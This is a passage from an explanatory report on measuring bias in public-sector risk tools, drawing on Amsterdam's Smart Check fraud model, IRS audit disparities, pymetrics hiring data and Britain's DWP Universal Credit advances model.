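false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × (1 − false negative rate)

For Smart Check's Dutch applicants, this comes to 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26, and for non-Dutch applicants, 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44. Both results match the published false positive rates.

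Now suppose a tool makes some correct flags and some wrong ones, and has the same false discovery rate for two groups with different base rates. The middle term is then the same for both groups, but the first term is different. So the groups must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

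- The scores mean what they claim to mean in each group. Of the women who score 30%, for example, 30% really do need investigating, and the same goes for the men.
- People who need investigating have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not need investigating have the same average score in both groups.

A set of scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Scores can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two situations nearly holds. The proof applies to scores from any source, including caseworkers who estimate risk by judgment.

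The theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure at once when base rates differ, but a tool that is far from equality may have room to improve on several measures together. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems support when it writes that, if base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias in the false discovery rate, the flag rate or both.

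Smart Check's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had thrown away about 35% of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random, so that both groups had the same flag rate. The gaps between the groups would have changed like this:

| Measure | Gap before (percentage points) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.2 |
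| False positive rate | 18.0 | 2.7 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 5.8 |

Four gaps shrink and none grows, although the gaps in the false positive share and the false negative rate change direction. So reducing one disparity does not always increase another. This would still be a bad policy, because it treats people differently based on their nationality, which may well be illegal, and lets through more applications that need checking.

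Making the model more accurate is a better way to reduce several gaps at once. With perfect predictions, there would be no wrong flags in either group, and the gap in flag rates would fall from 18.5 points to about 13, the difference between the base rates. If a vendor tells the benefits office that a disparity is mathematically unavoidable, the office should ask whether better information about claimants would reduce it.

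An agency can also choose which inequality to accept. With Smart Check's base rates, a tool could have a false positive rate of 15% and a false discovery rate of 33% for both groups, but it would then catch about 34% of the Dutch applicants who needed investigating and only 20% of the non-Dutch. That could be a reasonable choice if the main concern is to protect innocent people, but it would be a poor one for a tool that looks for people who need home care.

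### The first test and the city's choice

The city first tested Smart Check in what it called a pre-pilot. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

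The city judged the model by the false positive share. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It considered the false discovery rate but decided that this measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate. The city only had to check the people it had flagged and count all the applicants. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had applications that were in order.

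But even with an equal false positive share, honest applicants in one group can be more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in another. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. With the first model's base rates, that would be 28% of the Dutch applicants whose applications were in order (15 / 53) and 37% of the non-Dutch (15 / 40). Those non-Dutch applicants could fairly object to the city calling this equal. For a tool that selects people for investigation, the false positive rate is probably the better main measure where an agency can estimate it, with the false positive share as a fallback.

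The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before launching such a tool. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and advocates, about the tool. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age, but it stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

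None of the four measures can settle that objection, because comparing groups doesn't show whether the total number of wrong investigations is too high. A city could equalise its false positive shares by wrongly investigating more Dutch people. An assessment should therefore report that total as well as the gaps between groups.

### How reweighting works

Officials expected to cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they turned to a method called reweighting. A model normally learns from every past case equally, but reweighting makes some cases count more than others.

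Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. A model trained on these data can learn to give high scores to applicants with characteristics that are more common among non-Western applicants, even if nationality is not one of its inputs. A common correction is to weight the training records so that each group counts as having 50 people who needed investigating.

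| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not need it | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not need it | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts who needs investigating, so the model gains less by relying on facts that stand in for nationality. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions. It needed people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model could score a new applicant without it.

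Reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the test data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

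The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates, which the city's chosen measure did not capture. This trade-off between measures did happen here, though Lighthouse Reports is wrong that it always does. The city also did not try to correct biases other than those linked to nationality.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned officials in writing that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model discriminating against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The city went ahead with a pilot.

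### The pilot of 2023

For a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag these two groups.

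The model was also less useful than the tests had suggested. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers did. It was hardly better than they were at picking applications that needed investigating.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold for a flag too low, which fits the weakness in the training data. If only 7% of ordinary Dutch applicants needed investigating, that would be 70 in every 1,000. With the same error rates as before, the first model would find 31 of them and wrongly flag 240 of the other 930. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten when the base rate was 47%. An agency that tests a tool only on past investigations can therefore greatly underestimate its false discovery rate.

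A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but why the bias reversed is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected when the city applied the model to a different mix of people. But the city had chosen the weights by nationality, so that would not obviously explain the result for women. Chance may also have contributed, because the 1,600 applications produced only a modest number of wrong flags in each group.

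Accounts of the pilot also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. An agency planning a pilot should make sure it can compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot, because the human baseline from an earlier year may no longer apply.

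Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He accepted that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

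The testing worked, since the city found the fault within months and stopped using the model. But the city had already tested the model for bias, corrected it and approved the corrected version, and none of those steps predicted how it would perform on new applicants. The benefits office should treat a good result on old cases as permission to run a small pilot, and should not yet claim publicly that the tool is fair.

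### An audit by remote access

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that outside audits of AI systems in use at public agencies are still uncommon. Privacy law is one obstacle. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code, data and documents for Smart Check in January 2023, Amsterdam quickly handed over the models and documentation, but European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records.

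To get around this, the journalists wrote the tests and sent their code to the city. City officials ran the code on the real records and sent back only totals, which were the same four counts for each group as in the table of true and false positives above. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that the organization knows of.

The journalists received counts for eight ways of dividing applicants: by sex, by three age limits, by Dutch citizenship, by Western citizenship, and by full-time and part-time parenthood. The counts covered the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting. They were enough to calculate every measure in this section and track how each changed. The journalists published the counts and their code, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

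Lighthouse Reports admits two main limits. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have sent incorrect or invented numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. They were more worried that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. For example, it could not recreate its split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall conclusions were the same.

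An agency can prevent much of this by saving an exact copy of the data, the code and the model each time it runs a test. It could also let an independent official watch the outsiders' code run. Another safeguard is to include invented records for which the auditors already know the correct totals.

Totals also limit what auditors can find. If the city returns one set of counts for women and another for non-Dutch applicants, they cannot work out the result for non-Dutch women. They have to request that combination before the city runs the code. A very small group may create a privacy problem, because a table covering three people could reveal what happened to each of them.

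The process was slow and depended on the city's willingness to cooperate. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Still, remote access seems sensible for an agency that cannot release its records, and the benefits office could offer it to a university or a neighboring town's office.

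### How totals hide subgroups

Amsterdam's tests also missed a disparity between parents and non-parents because, as the city confirmed, its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Before reweighting, the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than non-parents. The outside analysis found that this gap grew after reweighting, and the model was still more likely to wrongly flag parents in the pilot.

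Reweighting changed how the model used its 15 facts, and the new combination happened to be worse for parents, though the impossibility results did not require this. Whenever an agency corrects a tool for one group, it should therefore recalculate the results for all the others.

A tool can also flag two groups at the same overall rate but at different rates within each kind of case. Suppose the benefits office's fraud tool flags 10% of women and 20% of men who claim housing support, but 20% of women and 10% of men who claim disability support. If half of the women and half of the men claim each benefit, the tool flags 15% of both sexes overall, and an assessor who looked only at the total would see no disparity.

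The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from private hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained nearly 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. The company trained a model for each client on the game results of at least 50 current employees and used it to recommend applicants who played similarly. It recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position, and the researchers expect that employers rejected most of the others without human review.

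They applied the "four-fifths rule", a guideline that US regulators use to decide which hiring practices deserve scrutiny. A practice fails if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, so the company passed, as it had in an earlier study by its own researchers.

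The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants from the group had stated their race. Of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, 10.6% failed the rule, as did 5.3% of the 883 tested for Asian applicants. These figures are corrected for the chance failures that come from running hundreds of tests. Without the correction, they would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

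The positions that failed attracted a disproportionate share of the applicants they disadvantaged. They received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended Black and Asian candidates for each of these jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gives a simplified example: if a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the averages look balanced. Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. For example, the overall ratio for Black applicants in computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the threshold, although one in six individual positions failed.

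New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example calculation appears to merge a vendor's data from many employers. A vendor that follows the example could pass even if its model would fail on some clients' data. A public agency should ask for results on its own cases and divide them by type of benefit, local office and stage of the process. It should choose these divisions in advance to limit false alarms.

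The study has important limits because it covers one company with an unusual method and could not measure how good the applicants were. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, the hiring equivalent of flag rates, so a failure does not prove that a model made more mistakes about Black applicants. It also does not prove that the employer broke the law. Still, the contrast between the totals and the individual positions does not depend on how good the applicants were.

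Testing each position separately can miss another kind of harm, in which organisations that share a supplier all reject the same people. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. The researchers found no such excess in the field experiment at 108 large American companies, which did not all depend on one supplier. If several agencies bought the same fraud tool, it might wrongly flag the same person's claims for housing support, unemployment benefit and a tax refund. Each agency could find acceptable error rates in its own data without noticing that the errors repeatedly affected the same people.

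The researchers also had no usable record of race for 62% of applicants, who had either not stated it or belonged to none of the four groups in the analysis. They did not guess the missing information. They expect their results to underestimate the problem, because some Black and Asian applicants are missing from the counts and some positions that would have failed had too few applicants of known race to test.

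## When outcome data are missing or misleading

Amsterdam knew its applicants' nationality, and in the first test its staff reinvestigated everyone the model flagged. Many agencies have less data. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, does not record taxpayers' race and learns whether a tax return was accurate only if it audits the return. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated taxpayers' race and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers roughly three to five times as often as other taxpayers. They then used random audits to trace much of the gap to what the IRS had set its software to look for.

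### Estimating race from names and addresses

Their method combines a person's neighbourhood, first name and surname. Suppose the benefits office wants to estimate whether a claimant is Black, and 20% of people in the claimant's neighbourhood are. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the first name is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, and the surname four times as common, the odds become:

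0.25 × 3 × 4 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% probability that the claimant is Black. Recording every such claimant as Black would be wrong about a quarter of the time, so the office should split each claimant between the two groups in proportion to the probability, as in this example with five claimants.

| Claimant | Probability of being Black | Probability of not being Black | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
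| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| E | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| **Total** | **2.0** | **3.0** | |

The estimated flag rate for each group is the sum of its probabilities for the flagged claimants, A and C, divided by its total:

- Black claimants: (0.9 + 0.2) / 2.0 = 55%
- Other claimants: (0.1 + 0.8) / 3.0 = 30%

The estimated gap is 25 percentage points. The arithmetic is the same for millions of people.

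This estimate is biased if the tool treats Black claimants differently from other people with the same estimated probability. If the tool flags 100 of 1,000 claimants like C, the method assigns 20 of those flags to Black claimants and 80 to the rest. But if the tool penalises something more common among the Black claimants, such as being unmarried, perhaps 35 of the 100 flagged claimants are Black. The method then assigns 15 flags to the wrong group and understates the gap.

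Elzayn and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from the same data. They fitted a straight line relating people's estimated probability of being Black to their chance of an audit, then calculated the difference in the line's predicted audit chance between probabilities of 0 and 1. For the five claimants, this gives a gap of about 54 points. This estimate tends to err in the opposite direction from the first. If Black people with distinctively Black names are poorer on average, and the tool flags poor people more often, the line will be too steep. When both errors run in these directions, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

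The researchers checked this with about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both errors were in the expected directions. The estimated probabilities were also reasonably accurate, although they may have been too low for people claiming a tax credit for low earners. An agency that doesn't know the race of at least some group of people can't make these checks, and it should not assume that the true value lies between its two estimates.

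The method costs little, because the agency already holds names and addresses and the US government publishes most of the other data. Its main drawback is imprecision. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of being Black of 90% or more, so most people in the Black total were counted as fractions. Names and addresses also reveal too little about some characteristics, such as disability, to be useful. The office should keep the estimates from caseworkers, who don't need to know a claimant's estimated race.

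### Surveys and linked records

Asking people their ethnicity is more direct, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the office's fraud tool flags 200 of 1,000 minority claimants (20%) and 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that 80% of the unflagged minority claimants answer a voluntary question about ethnicity, but only 50% of the flagged ones do. Then 740 minority claimants answer, of whom 100 (13.5%) were flagged. If flagging has no effect on whether other claimants answer, their measured rate is still 10%, so the measured gap is 3.5 points instead of 10.

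A stricter rule used by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) would catch the problem here, despite the seemingly healthy 74% response rate among minority claimants. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's published fairness assessment of a fraud model, the department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people answer, both among those the model rates as high-risk and among the rest. The response rate in the high-risk group was below 70%, so DWP did not use the survey at all.

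The rule prevents a misleading result but leaves the department with no result. DWP could have learned more by following up a random sample of people who had not answered, or by calculating how much the missing answers could have changed the figures.

A third option is to link claimants' records to their census answers. Researchers have linked American tax records this way, mostly to study subjects other than tax, but Elzayn and colleagues report that legal and institutional limits kept them from doing so. Their match with voter records shows how an agency could protect privacy. Treasury economists matched names and addresses in a separate, secured system and gave the other researchers only anonymised results.

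Linkage gives the agency people's own answers, including those of claimants who ignored its survey. But negotiating access takes months, and some people will not match. The North Carolina exercise found a unique match for only 47%. The benefits office can therefore start most quickly with estimates, and a linkage every few years would show how far off they are.

### Checking people the tool did not flag

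Even if the office knows everyone's ethnicity, it usually knows whether a claim was correct only if somebody investigated it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns from or that an auditor checks the model against.

Suppose the office's tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and 400 of the flagged claims turn out to contain an error. The office knows that 60% of the flags were wrong, but not how many errors the tool missed, so it can't tell whether the tool misses more errors among men than among women. Old investigations won't help much, because staff chose those cases on suspicion, as with Smart Check's training data. If staff rarely suspected self-employed people, the records will contain few of their errors, and a model trained on those records will rarely flag self-employed people either.

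The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the claims that the tool did not flag. Suppose the office checks 300 of the 9,000 and finds errors in 15, or 5%. Because the sample is random, the office can expect errors in about 5% of the remaining claims too. That makes roughly 450 missed errors, so the tool caught 400 out of about 850, or 47%. The 95% confidence interval for the 5% runs from about 3% to 8%, which puts the missed errors somewhere between 270 and 720. To compare groups, the office needs a large enough sample from each.

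The burden of random checks falls partly on claimants. In this example, the office questions 285 people with correct claims without any grounds for suspicion. It can make this less unpleasant by continuing their payments and asking for documents instead of visiting their homes. But it has to check flagged and unflagged claims equally thoroughly. If the random checks are less thorough, they will find fewer errors, and the tool will seem to miss fewer than it does.

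Investigators should also not know which cases came from the random sample, or they may search harder in the cases the tool flagged. DWP handles this well by sending staff a mix of requests that its model rated high-risk and low-risk, without showing them the rating or telling them that the model referred the case.

The IRS runs the most demanding version of random sampling. Each year from 2010 to 2014, it selected about 13,500 to 15,500 tax returns at random and examined them almost line by line. These made up only about 2% of audited returns for 2014, but without them Elzayn and colleagues could not have tested other ways of choosing whom to audit.

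A random sample doesn't help if the investigation records the wrong answer. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by post, and if a taxpayer doesn't reply in time, it generally disallows the claim. Someone who moved and never saw the letter may therefore be recorded as having claimed too much. Before using such records to train or judge a tool, the office should separate the claims that investigators found to be wrong from those disallowed because the taxpayer didn't reply.

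### Predicting the wrong thing

A tool can also be accurate but unfair if the agency chose the wrong outcome for it to predict. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a substitute for the patient's need for care. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019.

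*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, the number of Black patients would have risen from 177 to 465.

An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs could easily have missed this, because the predictions could have looked equally accurate for both groups. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the health of patients with the same score.

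The benefits office could make the same mistake with home care. If officers had awarded women fewer hours than men with the same needs, a tool trained on those awards would learn to do the same. Checking its predictions against past awards would not reveal this bias. The office should instead compare how many men and how many women can wash, dress and cook without help when the tool recommends the same hours for them.

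Changing what a model predicts can be expensive. Agencies often predict costs, past decisions or arrests because those are already in their databases, but they have to send someone to visit people to find out what they can do for themselves. The new measure may also be flawed. For instance, a count of diagnosed illnesses understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want every consequential audit to record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered, and why any substitute measure represents the real goal. Writing this page or two before the office buys anything is little work compared with finding a badly chosen target later. The record won't settle disagreements about the goal itself, and the IRS case shows how much can depend on them.

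### How the IRS chose whom to audit

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited roughly one in 200. They estimated that the IRS audited roughly 12 to 17 of every 1,000 Black taxpayers and about 4 of every 1,000 others, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

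The IRS did not use race to select returns, so the researchers looked for indirect causes. One possible cause was the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the pay of low and middle earners. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But this explained only part of the disparity, because among EITC claimants, Black taxpayers were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits.

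Larger errors by Black claimants would not explain the disparity either. The researchers divided EITC claimants into ten bands by how much tax they had underreported and estimated that the IRS audited Black claimants more often in every band.

The kind of error the IRS was looking for largely explains this. About three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited came from an automated programme designed to find people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The programme was not designed to find the most missing tax.

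Two invented taxpayers illustrate the difference. One hides $30,000 of business income, which saves him $5,000 in tax and makes him appear poor enough for a $2,000 credit. The other claims $4,000 in credits for two grandchildren who lived with her for five months of the year, when the rules require more than six. He costs the government $7,000, which is $3,000 more than she does, but a programme that counts only credits will rank her first because she wrongly claimed $4,000 in credits and he claimed $2,000.

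Among EITC claimants, those with the most underreported tax tended to have business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children. The researchers used the random audits to simulate two ways of choosing whom to audit. Targeting overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while targeting all underreported tax selected them at a lower rate.

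The choice of target did not account for all of the actual disparity, which was larger than the differences in overclaimed credits would justify. The researchers suggest that the available data, such as records of child custody, may predict errors better for one group than for the other. Their evidence on this point is weaker, because IRS rules prevented them from describing the agency's actual model in detail.

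The IRS had reasons for its choice. Officials estimate that about a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and the government treats refundable credits as a priority. Credit audits are also cheap because the IRS can ask for proof by post, while business audits take longer. In the simulation, targeting all underreported tax while auditing the same number of EITC claimants cost more per audit but found more unpaid tax. Someone who cared only about revenue could therefore also have favoured the change, if the IRS had the staff for it.

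In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial findings supported the study's conclusion. He later promised substantially fewer audits by mail of the EITC and some other credits. The IRS does not appear to have published a new estimate of audit rates by race, so outsiders can't tell how far the gap has narrowed.

A new measurement would need to cover EITC claimants separately. If the IRS halved its EITC audits without changing how it chose whom to audit, the gap in percentage points among claimants would also halve. But a Black claimant would still be about three or four times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

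### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has tested its fraud model for disparities, but it has been slow to publish the results. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can request an advance before their first payment. Since 2021-22 the model has scored these requests for fraud risk, and staff review those with high scores.

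Ministers at first refused to publish the results of the trials, saying fraudsters could use them. An annual report later said that a fairness analysis had raised no "immediate concerns" but, as Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* complained, left out the results. The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

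The assessment DWP published in July 2025 covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice the rate in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
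| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 covers an unusual group that made up only 0.1% of the data, so the result for people aged 55 to 65 is more important. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of their referrals were correct, so they were at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred. Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be wrongly referred.

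DWP accepted that the model was working less well than it expected for older claimants, and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It kept using the model meanwhile, arguing that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination. Staff make every decision, and when they approved a request that the model had referred, the median delay was one day. A wrong referral was therefore a much smaller burden for most people than an Amsterdam investigation, though the median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

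DWP's test for a good result is too lenient. DWP treats a disparity as reassuring if both ratios lie on the same side of 1, and it approved the results for couples on that basis. If the model referred 100 of every 1,000 single claimants, 30 of them correctly, DWP's ratios imply that it referred 83 of every 1,000 claimants in couples, only 6 of them correctly. It would then have wrongly referred 77 of every 1,000 claimants in couples, compared with 70 of every 1,000 single claimants. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened because DWP published only the ratios. They could if it also published the four basic counts for each group.

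DWP also holds better evidence than it published. Its staff check a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so it could estimate how much fraud the model misses in each age group. But in the assessment it uses the sample only to calculate that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. DWP describes the comparison sample as high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If it had simply pooled equal numbers of each, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, because high-risk requests would have made up half the sample. DWP presumably weighted the results, but it does not explain how.

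DWP tested only age among the characteristics protected by British equality law. It had too few survey answers on the others and reported that it could find no direct substitute for them. Elzayn and colleagues faced the same gap in their data and still produced a useful range, so Amnesty International went too far when it told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). First names alone would give DWP a fair estimate of sex. Ethnicity would be harder, because the American method may not be as accurate for British names and neighbourhoods.

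The model's benefits were also modest. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost. Small savings make the disparities harder to justify, particularly because the fairness assessment had defended the model partly by citing the scale of fraud.

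DWP has since published an official transparency record for the model, but Trendall found that it had withheld details in 17 fields, citing the prevention of crime. Secrecy about the model's inputs is defensible, because a fraudster who knew them could adjust an application to avoid referral. But knowing how many people aged 55 to 65 the model wrongly referred would probably not help a fraudster.

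The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an outside body that protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026 after seeing classified information from DWP. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that this information satisfied the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But Smart Check did not use nationality either, and DWP's own figures show that its model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The IMA was also satisfied with DWP's wider safeguards, but outsiders can't assess that judgment without the evidence.

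DWP sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, and the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) went online in September. According to Trendall, DWP planned to use that assessment to explain the model's retraining, so the 2025 ratios may no longer describe the version in use.

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", but gave no rates. The advances model does refer requests to staff as possible fraud, so the answer depends on a narrow reading of the question.

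DWP is testing a model that would select existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews look for incorrect claims of any kind, so a reply about fraud investigations might not cover them either. If DWP also reviews a random sample of claims the model does not select, and asks those claimants about their sex, ethnicity and disability during the review, it could measure most of what it could not measure for advances.

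## Separating the tool's effect from the staff's

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions defends its fraud model partly by saying that staff make every decision. Staff can catch a model's mistakes but can also add their own, so the model's error rates are not the error rates that claimants experience. An officer may follow a score, ignore it, or read the same score differently for different people. To find out how a tool affects people, an agency has to assess it together with the staff who use it.

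### How staff respond to a tool

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool even when other available information shows that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when an officer in the benefits office awards too few hours because the summary left out the washing problem. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag, as when an officer investigates a claimant with a high fraud score without looking at the payslips in the file that explain it. Earlier research suggests that people rely too much on such tools when tasks are complex and time is short, and both conditions are common in most benefits offices.

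Some people have the opposite problem, called algorithm aversion. They see a tool make a mistake and stop using it, even when it would help them.

Selective override means staff reject the tool's output more often for one group than for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely.

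### How overrides change a disparity

In a hypothetical example, the benefits office receives claims from 800 honest men and 800 honest women. Before it had a fraud tool, officers wrongly investigated 70 of the men and 80 of the women. The new tool wrongly flags 80 of each, so its false positive rate is 10% for both sexes.

Officers then review each flag and cancel those that seem mistaken. Many flags come from gaps in work records. The officers recognise seasonal building work as an innocent reason for a gap, but are slower to accept caring for a parent as one. They cancel 40 of the men's wrong flags and 20 of the women's.

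Staff can also correct an uneven tool. If the tool had wrongly flagged 80 men and 120 women, officers who understood both reasons for a gap might have cancelled 30 of the men's flags and 70 of the women's, leaving 50 wrongful flags in each group.

| | Honest men investigated | Honest women investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Officers without a tool | 70 | 80 |
| Even tool, if officers followed every flag | 80 | 80 |
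| Even tool, after overrides | 40 | 60 |
| Uneven tool, if officers followed every flag | 80 | 120 |
| Uneven tool, after overrides | 50 | 50 |

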